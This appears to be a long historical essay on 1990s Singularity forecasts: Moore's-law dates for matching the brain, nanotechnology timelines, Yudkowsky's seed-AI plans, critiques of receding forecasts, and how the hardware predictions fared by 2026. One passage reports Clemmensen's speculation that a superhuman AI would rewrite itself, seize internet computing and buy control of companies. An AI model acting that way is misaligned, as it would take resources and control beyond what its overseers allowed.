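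If the leap comes at the end of 2010, ordinary progress has already brought the best computer to 6 × 10¹⁴ ops, about 400 times its 1997 power. The leap raises this to 6 × 10²⁰ ops, about 6,000 times the brain estimate. Computers therefore pass the brain estimate at the end of 2010 instead of the start of 2022, which is 11 years earlier. The leap is worth 30 years of progress, but the other 19 years' worth only takes computers further past the brain. If the leap comes after the start of 2022, computers have already matched the brain, so the crossing date doesn't change.

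For any arrival date before the crossing, the number of years saved is the smaller of two quantities:

- doubling time × log₂(size of the leap)
- original crossing date − arrival date of assemblers

The table applies this rule to a hundredfold leap and a millionfold leap, with the same brain estimate and doubling time.

| Assemblers arrive | Best computer on the trend | Leap needed to match the brain at once | Years saved by a hundredfold leap | Years saved by a millionfold leap |
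|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 6 × 10¹² ops | 17,000-fold | 10 | 21 |
| End of 2005 | 6 × 10¹³ ops | 1,700-fold | 10 | 16 |
| End of 2010 | 6 × 10¹⁴ ops | 160-fold | 10 | 11 |
| End of 2015 | 6 × 10¹⁵ ops | 16-fold | 6 | 6 |
| End of 2020 | 6 × 10¹⁶ ops | 1.6-fold | 1 | 1 |
| After early 2022 | above 10¹⁷ ops | none | 0 | 0 |

A millionfold leap at the end of 2010 saves only one year more than a hundredfold leap, and from 2015 on the two save the same amount of time. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, that assemblers would come early. People who thought the Moore's law dates were too late had to show this, but they did not need to defend a figure like Yudkowsky's quadrillion.

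The argument also depends on a high estimate of the brain's power. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ ops and the same doubling time, computers match the brain by early 2007, and assemblers in 2010 would be too late to affect the date. With 10¹⁷ ops but a doubling time of 12 months, computers match the brain at about the start of 2014, and assemblers at the end of 2010 would bring that date forward by three years.

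The result changes if silicon stops improving before the crossing. If progress ends in 2012, as Moore's five generations would suggest, the best computer then performs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ops, about a 65th of the higher brain estimate, and silicon machines of the same size and price never get any closer. If assemblers then arrive in 2030, they make the crossing possible that year, eight years after the Moore's law date of 2022. So if the trend is specific to silicon, Moore's law dates could be too early as well as too late.

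There was little evidence about when assemblers would come. The dates people had suggested or could extrapolate ran from 2000 to the 2040s, on both sides of 2022. In his letter of November 1996, Yudkowsky expected superhuman intelligence to arrive before nanotechnology became as ordinary as it is in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. That is compatible with assemblers arriving first if they quickly led to superhuman intelligence. In the October 1997 message where he gave 2008 as the most probable year for the Singularity, he wrote that nanotechnology "might well be a single breakthrough away", and that a breakthrough could happen at any time. This may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough before 2022 rather than after.

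*The Plan to Singularity* gives probabilities for when nanotechnology would arrive. Yudkowsky began with Drexler's prediction of 2015, which Wired had published in 1995, and adjusted it for other experts' guesses and for later developments. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance by 2012. He then moved the even-chance date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. On the original numbers, assemblers were almost certain to arrive before a crossing date of 2022. But if the remaining 35% is split evenly between early and late dates, they had only about a one in six chance of arriving before 2007, when the trend reaches Moravec's estimate. Yudkowsky called these figures guesses, and he didn't derive them from a schedule of the remaining work.

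### Hardware without the software

An earlier crossing date brings an earlier Singularity only if somebody can use the hardware to produce greater-than-human intelligence. In "Paths to the Singularity", written in April 1996, Clemmensen thought that assemblers, genetic engineering, neural implants or AI could set off the Singularity. If the assembler did so, he expected it to happen through a massive increase in computing power before it could happen in any other way.

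But Clemmensen thought a more likely route was a partnership between people and a computer system, in which people would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions while the system stored information, calculated and displayed the results. The partnership would need a screen like a flight simulator's, a joystick and a microphone. He thought existing hardware was probably good enough, and wrote that "the software is the hard part".

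Clemmensen predicted that once such a system was slightly more inventive than the most intelligent human, it would rewrite its own software and make full use of the internet's computers within hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order new machine tools, which would take three weeks at most. It would build assemblers only after that. Since superhuman intelligence would produce the assemblers, waiting for them would delay the Singularity. Clemmensen therefore recommended better software development tools as the most cost-effective way to bring it closer.

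Bostrom gave a stronger reason to think that assemblers would help. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, he argued that nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the brain. Researchers could then try to produce the software with methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which he thought might succeed within a few years. If that proved too difficult, they could upload outstanding human brains and run them faster than in life. He thought the Singularity would be delayed if uploading also failed.

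Uploading could get around the software problem because it would require a sufficiently detailed scan of a brain and an accurate model of its parts, but not an understanding of how the whole brain produces intelligence. In a 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom wrote that mature molecular nanotechnology could make this possible. The upload would at first have the same abilities as the original brain but could run much faster, which he called weak superintelligence. People might then improve its design to produce a mind that was better as well as faster. Vinge thought uploading also had the advantage of avoiding most of the usual arguments that machine intelligence is impossible.

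Uploading may require much more computing power than the forecasts in Bostrom's original paper assumed. He estimated in the same postscript that simulating a whole brain in the detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss and American effort to model brain tissue, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. If computing power doubled every 18 months from the level of the 1997 supercomputer, it would reach that figure in mid-2033. Assemblers could then be developed up to 11 years later before the trend made them unnecessary. A millionfold leap at the end of 2010 would still provide 30 times the power needed.

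Uploading would also require scanning a brain, which is a further difficulty. Kurzweil thought that researchers could already scan a frozen brain in thin slices, though not fast enough. He expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan living brains from inside. Machines that could travel through a brain and record its connections would be much more advanced than the first assembler, so uploading might come long after cheap nanocomputers.

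Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* describes a "brute force" seed AI that would use the power of nanocomputers to make up for poor software. Programmers would design it in advance and run it as soon as nanocomputers became available. The program would be less intelligent than a person but would search through many more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second against Kasparov's two. (The usual figure is about 200 million positions a second.) If the program could recognize what in its own design needed improving, it might work its way up to human intelligence, and the Singularity would then come almost as soon as nanocomputers did. Yudkowsky called this the most effective preparation for nanotechnology arriving first, but he left open whether brute force could produce human intelligence.

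Chess is an easy case for brute force because a program can list every legal move and recognize a win. A program that redesigns itself also needs a reliable way to tell whether the new version is more intelligent, and a faster computer doesn't provide one. In October 1997 Yudkowsky had proposed the even cruder method of running random program code until a superhuman mind appeared. But each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, so a computer a quadrillion times as fast could extend an exhaustive search by only 50 bits, or about six characters of text. The method would work only if suitable programs were very short or very common.

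Yudkowsky's estimates suggest that hardware was not the main obstacle. In September 1998 he thought his project would take five years with hardware equal to the brain, or about ten years without it, using a substantial part of the existing internet. He concluded that a Singularity needed no technical progress outside his own field, and that "we passed the point of no return in 1996". In his message of 5 October 1997, he had allowed that nanotechnology might exist for years before anyone worked out how to make minds run fast. He imagined using it to speed up neurons and said that the result might simply be convulsions.

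The fourth premise is therefore more doubtful for ordinary AI than for uploading. If Bostrom was right that neuroscience would provide enough knowledge by 2012, assemblers at the end of 2010 would bring human-level AI forward by about ten years, because the software would be ready little more than a year after the hardware. If the software took until 2030, hardware from 2010 would help only to the extent that it let researchers work faster. Moravec's view that AI had stagnated for lack of computing power gives some reason to expect faster research, but nobody in the debate estimated how much faster.

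### From a forecast to a deadline

By the time he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky was no longer trying to find the most likely date. He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it explained how to change the future. He set 2010 as the target for completing a seed AI and said that 2005 would be better, basing both years on his estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005.

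Yudkowsky had come to see nanotechnology as the technology most likely to destroy humanity. He expected governments and other organizations to develop its military uses as fast as possible, and nuclear war or war with nanotechnological weapons to follow soon after. A superhuman AI might prevent this if it were created first. Nanotechnology could still help create the AI by greatly increasing computing power, but he no longer wanted to wait for nanotechnology.

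Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the then-current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. The AI date assumed no nanocomputers, and the uploading date assumed no help from molecular nanotechnology, so neither included the effects that Bostrom and Clemmensen had described. He used the dates to decide what was worth speeding up. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and effort could close the gap. Uploading was 30 years behind and harder to accelerate, so he thought it was practically impossible for it to arrive first.

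He planned to start an open-source AI project and build an industry around it, beginning with tools to help programmers find errors. A non-profit Singularity Institute would support the work and eventually rent a supercomputer to run the finished seed AI. He estimated that the project could start with about $100,000. He had dropped an earlier plan to run the program across the internet, mainly because it could attract public or government opposition.

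With a doubling time of 18 months, the best supercomputer at the end of 2010 would have about 1/160 of the 10¹⁷ ops that Yudkowsky had earlier estimated for the brain. The plan could meet its target only if computers improved faster than that or a seed AI needed much less computing power than a brain. Yudkowsky had already argued for the second possibility, and he expected the main difficulty to be the enormous amount of original design and programming.

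If nanotechnology came first anyway, Yudkowsky wanted the design for the brute-force seed AI to be ready. He also proposed planning survival stations in space and making sure Zyvex knew the project's members, so that the members could get early access to nanocomputers. The doubling argument now had a smaller role. In his advice on publicity, he recommended startling readers quickly with the opening question of "Staring into the Singularity", about what happens when AIs do the computer research.

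After the Singularity Institute was created in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. He now thought a private research team might be able to develop a seed AI with fewer resources and without first creating an AI industry.

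## How the dates were criticised and revised

In October 1997 Yudkowsky gave the Extropians list a date of 2008 for the Singularity. He had extrapolated it from the way other people's predicted dates were moving, not calculated it from Moore's law or a schedule for nanotechnology. Finney replied that the Singularity wasn't getting any closer, because people always put it 20 to 30 years away.

### A forecast made from other forecasts

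By Yudkowsky's reckoning, the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995, or one year earlier every year. If this continued, the date that people expected in year *y* would be 2035 − (*y* − 1980). The Singularity would come when the expected date was the current year:

2035 − (*y* − 1980) = *y*, so *y* = 2007.5

He gave the result as 2008, and called this his "oddest calculating method yet". The same calculation can be done with waiting times. The Singularity was forecast to be 55 years away in 1980 and 25 years away in 1995, so the wait had shrunk by two years for every year that passed. At that rate, the remaining 25 years would take twelve and a half.

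Yudkowsky drew his line through only two points, and a straight line can pass through any two. He also gave no reason why forecasts should keep moving at the same rate. *The Socio-technological Singularity*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, describes a similar graph by Peter Peeters. He plotted the delay between a discovery and its first practical use for about a dozen inventions, and the line reached zero in 2000. Taken literally, the line would mean that people have put every later discovery to use immediately.

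Finney answered Yudkowsky the same day. He doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035, or had even known about the Singularity then. Their dispute was about the 1980 figure, since the 1995 prediction of 2020 was 25 years off and fits Finney's rule. If people in 1980 had also expected to wait 25 years, their date was 2005, and the expected date was moving a year later every year and would never arrive.

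Yudkowsky had lent out his books, so he defended the figure from memory. He thought that Moravec had made the first calculation for human-equivalent AI in about 1980, or possibly 1984, and got 2035. If it was 1984, the same method gives mid-2005 instead of 2008. The next morning Finney sent Yudkowsky the dates from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which were 22 and 42 years ahead, and added that few people would find 2008 reasonable.

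### Where 2035 came from

Moravec's known forecasts from around 1980 are much earlier than 2035. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (revised 1978), judged computers up to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. In a later history of his predictions, he recalled that by the end of the 1970s he expected this to take about 20 years, until about 2000. If Yudkowsky had started from 2000 instead of 2035, the expected date would have moved 20 years later in the fifteen years to 1995, so his method would have given no date.

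Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, called 2035 "the most common guess" for the near edge of the Singularity. To support it, they estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁷ bits a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 synapses each and a peak rate of 1,000 signals a second. A personal computer in 1998 handled about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 such computers. The brain was therefore about 50,000 times as powerful as those 100 combined. Sixteen doublings of two years each would close the gap in 2030, so even this calculation doesn't produce 2035.

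The 2035 date may have come from population growth rather than Moore's law. Dani Eder, who helped write that answer, also derived a date of about 2035 from the growth of world population. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the same date, found by extending the hyperbolic curve of population growth to the point where it becomes infinite. Yudkowsky put that point in 2029 and attributed 2035 to Moore's law. It is unclear which calculation came first, but 2035 seems to have had two unrelated justifications.

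Sandberg (2000), in *A (not very convincing) singularity paper*, told the list about another date, from a fit to population and economic data that reached infinity in 2058, give or take five years. He objected that the equations were bound to produce a singularity at some date, and that the population data stopped before birth rates began to fall.

In his March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky called the 2035 projection "obsolete, on both counts", apparently meaning both Moore's law and the estimate of the brain. He didn't explain why, but if hardware speed doubles every 18 months instead of every two years, the sixteen doublings take 24 years and end in 2022, close to the 2021 date in the later version of his essay.

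Even after his verdict, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* still mentioned 2035 as a year when some people expected AI and nanotechnology to be in full force. Hibbert and colleagues reported at second hand that Drexler thought nanotechnology would bring the Singularity much sooner.

### Why a date might keep receding

Finney thought people could guess what technology would do in the next ten years but had no idea what it would do beyond 20, so they were inclined to "put our wonders safely in the 20-30 year period". He said AI had been 20 to 30 years away since the 1950s.

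Others had made the same complaint. When Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within 30 years, the writer Charles Platt pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous 30. Vinge recorded the remark in his essay and, to avoid "relative-time ambiguity", added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. Naming years doesn't make a forecast more accurate, but it makes it harder to push the date back unnoticed. The same essay quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s thought that engineers would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century.

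Yudkowsky dismissed the early AI forecasts as "wild optimism" and contrasted them with extrapolations from past rates of progress. Finney replied that extrapolations fail too, and reminded Yudkowsky of G. Harry Stine. Gregory Sullivan's message to the list, *PREDICTION* (1996), had summarized Stine's 1961 article "Science Fiction is Too Conservative". Stine graphed the speed of vehicles over time and concluded that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. Other curves in the article predicted that anyone born after 2000 would have an unlimited lifespan, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates.

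Stine's speed curve is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's halving series, which also becomes infinite on a definite date, than to forecasts that computers will match the brain, which need only a limited number of further doublings. But Stine had made a forecast of the second kind too. He estimated that the brain had four billion neural circuits and thought engineers might build a computer with as many by 1970. Sullivan called the four billion pure guesswork, and Bostrom's later figure for neurons alone was 25 times as high. Sullivan still thought Stine might be more right than wrong in outline, and recommended the article to anyone who liked to put dates on predictions.

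How serious the criticism is also depends on how the Singularity is defined. If it is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a forecast whose date keeps receding has been wrong each time. If it is the limit of what people can foresee, the date should recede. Hibbert and colleagues expected this of Vinge's version, which they understood as a horizon that "moves with us", and More and Kurzweil also described a horizon that recedes as people approach it.

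In May 1996, Clemmensen predicted a Singularity within a decade. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted in October 1997, he called himself the list's most radical believer because of this prediction. "Paths to the Singularity" argues that inventions such as the printing press and the computer were thresholds that each raised the rate of progress, and that the next threshold would let people generate the equivalent of many more. Clemmensen offered this as an analogy and denied that it was a mathematical model. The analogy supports expecting a sudden change, but it cannot be used to calculate a year.

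Yudkowsky disputed Clemmensen's claim to be the more radical of the two. He thought the Singularity could happen on any day, though he meant this "more in the sense of potential than probability". He expected several years to pass before anyone invested heavily in the necessary research. He gave odds of two to one that either the Singularity or the destruction of the world would follow within two years of that investment.

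### Changes in the hardware dates

A sound calculation from Moore's law should give the same date whenever it is made. A forecaster who repeats it a year later starts from a later year, but computers have also advanced another year along the trend, and the two changes cancel. The date moves only if hardware departs from the trend or the forecaster changes the estimate of the brain's computing power, the doubling time or the kind of computer.

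Moravec's dates moved mostly because he changed the kind of computer he based them on. In 1974 he worked out that a million linked chips might match the brain, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. No such project appeared. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected AI researchers to get even a supercomputer, so he began to ask when an affordable machine would be powerful enough. The table is based on his 2004 account.

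| Time of forecast | Brain estimate | Computer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² ops | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² ops | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ ops | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ ops | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

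The date in the last row is 46 years later than in the first. If "a few billion" means three, the price falls by a factor of three million, which takes 21.5 doublings of computing power per dollar. The hundredfold rise in the brain estimate adds another 6.6. In Moravec's 1974 chart, the cost of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade, or by half every 18 months. At that rate the 28 doublings take 42 years, so the two changes explain nearly the whole delay, and the hardware trend itself had hardly slipped.

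Moravec's dates for machines that think like people are closer to Finney's description. In 1988, *Mind Children* put human equivalence 40 years away, and ten years later Moravec again expected it in 40 years.

Kurzweil barely changed his date. He gave 2030 in his 1995 talk, and his later books gave 2029 as the year a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because the books kept the same year, the predicted wait fell from 30 years in 1999 to 24 in 2005.

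Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity depends on his choice of threshold, a billion times all human intelligence. In the argument that AI Impacts reconstructed from *The Singularity Is Near*, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, and the threshold then determines the date. He could as easily have chosen a million times all human intelligence, which would make the date ten doublings earlier, or at most about nine years on his curve.

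By Yudkowsky's account, he asked Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004 why computers would stay on the same curve for decades after machines reached human level. Machines thinking thousands of times faster than people could do thousands of years of research in that time. Kurzweil replied that this faster research was what would keep Moore's law on track. His answer resembles Hanson's point that design tasks become harder as designers improve, but Kurzweil gave no reason to expect the growing difficulty to offset the faster research exactly.

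Bostrom published his revisions as postscripts to his paper. At first, the evidence favoured early dates. In October 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a supercomputer of 10¹³ ops for 2000, which was on the trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he found that hardware was advancing "somewhat faster than expected", and IBM planned to have a machine of more than 10¹⁵ ops by about 2005. He repeated that the relevant trend was computing power per dollar, now that supercomputers were gaining more from additional processors than from faster ones.

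By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of about 10¹⁴ ops for the brain, and Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Moravec's low estimate had always assumed very efficient software, but it gained some support from a study of early auditory processing that led to a similar figure. Bostrom's Blue Brain figure raised the top of the range to 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates was now 17.6 doublings, or about 26 years at 18 months per doubling, compared with 15 years in the original paper.

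In March 2008 Bostrom added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately when he outlined the case for superhuman AI by 2033. He had not meant to deny that someone could make a case against it, and he put the probability below 50%. He presented this as a clarification, but the original paper gave no overall probability, so it is impossible to tell how much his opinion had changed.

### Giving up on the trend

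In notes that he added to his essay in 2003, Vinge still considered his range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable. But he became more critical of the kind of forecast that had produced it. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk at a conference of computer professionals, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and to prepare for several possible futures instead.

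He described four possible futures, three of which depended on how hardware developed. Exponential growth could end in collapse, for instance because of a weakness common to all semiconductors, on which nearly every other technology had come to depend. It could level off, leaving programmers to maintain old software indefinitely. Or it could continue long enough to produce the Singularity, which he still thought was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. In the fourth future, computerized law enforcement reached everywhere.

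For the case in which growth levels off, Vinge proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The greatest possible effectiveness of software, *E*, rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, *H*:

*E* = *k* log *H*

Here *k* is a constant. If *H* doubles every 18 months, *E* grows by the same fixed amount every 18 months. Exponential progress in hardware would then bring only steady progress in what computers can do, and the date when hardware matches the brain would have no special importance.

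Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how a future without the Singularity might unfold. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips they can't use, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends, even though no physical limit is in sight. Research on materials then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly programmers in 2040 wondering where the Singularity was.

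Assemblers also fail to appear in this future, because Vinge counted them among the advances that might depend on something like AI. This reverses the argument that nanotechnology would supply the hardware for AI. If he was right, nanotechnology could not save a forecast that had failed for lack of software.

Vinge still thought a Singularity more likely than any of these alternatives. According to *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk it hosted, he expected it in "the next few decades". If the summary is accurate, this forecast was vaguer than the range he had given Platt.

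Yudkowsky changed his method more than once, and by September 1999 he no longer based his date for AI on hardware. When someone on the list asked that month where his date of 2020 came from, he replied that it was how long he thought other AI researchers would need if he wasn't "running things".

By 2021 he had rejected dating AI from the brain's computing power, and he counted his own teenage forecasts among the method's failures. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building intelligent machines, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be read off a graph. The hardware requirement falls as knowledge grows, while the available hardware increases, so the hardware should eventually be sufficient, but nobody can say when without knowing the requirement.

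Yudkowsky supported this by comparing computation with energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. He was confident that engineers who understood intelligence could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses.

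A defender of Moravec could reply that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so competent engineers should be able to produce it with roughly the same resources. Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning applies to simpler animals, so supercomputers should match the vision and agility of spiders much better than they do. His criticism is very damaging to a forecast that picks a year because computers will match the brain by then, but less so to Moravec's more modest claim that computers a million times weaker than a brain were holding AI research back.

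### Past predictions as data

Finney had offered his rule as an impression. Fifteen years later, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested something close to it in *How We're Predicting AI*. They analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range and the median estimate from any group of experts.

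They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. This partly supports Finney, since the peak is near the range he named, but about two thirds of the predictions fell outside that peak, and experts' dates often differed by 50 years. The data did not support another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

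Armstrong and Sotala also criticised forecasts of the form "Moore's law hence AI", citing Bostrom's paper and a 1994 posting by Eder as examples. They distinguished between results that need only steady work and money, which people can predict fairly well, and results that need new ideas. For example, mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. A hardware trend is a good guide to progress from steady work, so a forecaster who relies on it has to show that AI needs no new ideas. Bostrom had at least tried to show this with his argument from neuroscience, but the date it gave was a guess.

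Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because they had misread a column of the spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. They thought the column showed whether the person making a prediction was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then repeated part of the analysis with people sorted by occupation. In the table, "general AI researchers" are those who work specifically on human-level AI.

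| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| General AI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Finney's rule therefore fits futurists and general AI researchers, the groups most like the people he was arguing with, much better than it fits anyone else. But the groups are small, so a single person can shift a percentage noticeably. One odd entry is a forecast of 2207. Armstrong admitted in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had made it himself in 2007 and no longer believed it.

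Meanwhile, Grace's organization, AI Impacts, had cleaned the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by removing survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. This left 65 predictions. AI Impacts then compared the year each prediction was made with the number of years it gave until AI. If people had agreed on a fixed date, the predicted wait would have shrunk by a year every year, and the correlation would be negative. On Yudkowsky's account of 1980 to 1995, the wait would have shrunk twice as fast. The correlation was 0.13, so if anything the wait had grown slightly.

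The median wait was about 30 years, at the top of Finney's range. The median date from which AI was considered more likely than not was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are a weak test of what happens over half a century.

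The sample also includes only people who chose to make a public prediction, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to do so. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly ten years later than these public statements. In a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, most of the computer scientists who answered did not expect human-level AI by 2014, then some 40 years away. The original data had counted all their answers as one prediction. Finney's claim that AI had been 20 to 30 years away since the 1950s may therefore describe the people who announced dates better than the field as a whole.

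## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Most of the dates given in the 1990s for hardware have now passed, and the hardware forecasts did well. The nanotechnology forecasts did badly. The AI forecasts are harder to score because some of their dates are still ahead and they don't all predict the same event.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. According to TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), IBM's BlueGene/L had doubled in size within six months and reached 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It therefore passed Moravec's estimate for the brain in late 2004 or early 2005, near the start of Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. It was still the only computer above 10¹⁴ in November 2005, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005).

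Bostrom forecast that hardware would reach his higher estimate, 10¹⁷ ops, between 2015 and 2024. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10¹⁷ in 2016 but reached 9.3 × 10¹⁶ on Linpack. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) lists a Linpack result of 1.22 × 10¹⁷ for Summit, the American computer that replaced it at the top of the ranking. Both 2016 and 2018 fall in the earlier half of Bostrom's range.

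| Brain estimate | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops (Moravec) | 2004–2008 | BlueGene/L, by June 2005 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ ops (Kurzweil) | by 2010 | Tianhe-2, about 2013 |
| 10¹⁷ ops (Bostrom) | 2015–2024 | TaihuLight in 2016 (peak), Summit in 2018 (measured) |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ ops (Blue Brain) | 2033, at 18 months per doubling | not yet |

Speed doubled about every 15 months, halfway between Bostrom's two assumptions, from the computer he started with in December 1997 to Summit in 2018. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that LineShine, the leader in November 2026, performed 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so speed has doubled only about every two years since Summit. LineShine is still more than twice as fast as an 18-month doubling from 1997 would predict.

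Linpack shows these computers at their best. LineShine also leads the ranking for a test that requires moving much more data per calculation, but it scores only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ there, or 1% of its Linpack result. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron would also require moving a great deal of data between processors, so the fastest computer of 2026 may still fall short of 10¹⁷ on that task.

### Why total power grew after chips stopped getting faster

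Finney had predicted in 1997 that chips would hit a limit within ten years because their voltage could not keep falling, and he was right about clock speed. Transistors that run at very low voltages don't switch off completely, so they leak current and waste power. By about 2005 designers could no longer lower the voltage much with each generation. A faster clock would have overheated the chip, so clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz.

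Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip. Intel's Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, a doubling about every 22 months, although part of the increase comes from the H100 being a much larger chip. Designers used the extra transistors to add more cores, which each run their own stream of instructions, and to let each core do more arithmetic at once.

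BlueGene/L had 65,536 cores, and TOP500 lists its chips at 700 megahertz. LineShine has 13.8 million cores running at 1.55 gigahertz, according to a Chinese news report, 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. It is about 16,000 times as fast as BlueGene/L was in June 2005, and the gain has three sources:

- 210 times as many cores
- a clock 2.2 times as fast
- about 35 times as much arithmetic per core in each clock cycle

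Even the small gain in clock speed is misleading, because BlueGene/L's chips were slow for their time. Another computer in the top five in June 2005 already had a clock speed of 2.2 gigahertz, higher than LineShine's.

Bostrom had expected something like this. He argued in 1997 that brain-like computation is so parallel that many moderately fast processors would be enough. If it were not so parallel, the hardware forecasts would have failed in about 2005, because a program that has to run one step at a time has gained little from the growth since then.

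The growth also took more electricity. Summit used 12 times as much power as BlueGene/L to do about 900 times as much work.

### The $1,000 computer

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, in the 2020s. A chart by Ponce, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the best-value graphics processor of 2022 at a little over 50 billion operations per second per dollar, in 2024 dollars. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, half of Moravec's figure. But $1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,900 in 2024, which would have bought nearly 10¹⁴.

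This comparison also favors Moravec in other ways. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains that the measure uses theoretical peak speed and includes only the graphics processor's price. A whole computer costs more and runs below its peak. Still, Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year, doubling every 21 months. At that rate, Moravec's date holds up even if the 2022 figure was several times too high.

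Kurzweil's date was too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second between 2020 and 2023, about 400 times what it bought in 2022. His assumption that neural calculations cost a hundredth as much as ordinary ones accounts for most of the gap. But he also predicted that the doubling time for performance per dollar would shrink to 11 months by 2023. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty corresponds to doubling times between 16 and 27 months, so growth did not speed up as he predicted.

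The best chips also now cost far more than $1,000. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) contrasts these chips with processors of the late twentieth century, which improved without the same increases in energy use and price.

### Nanotechnology without assemblers

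Nobody is known to have built an assembler. Researchers can place individual atoms, and in 2012 a group in Australia used a scanning tunnelling microscope to make a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. Chemists have made molecular motors and switches, and biochemists can fold DNA into designed shapes. But the microscope works slowly on one small surface, the DNA structures assemble themselves in liquid instead of being put together by a machine, and none of these methods produces a machine that can copy itself.

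In a 2006 review for Congress, the US National Research Council found that theorists could make calculations about the molecular manufacturing systems Drexler proposed, but that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds and efficiencies those systems would eventually reach. The review did not rule the systems out, and it gave no date for them.

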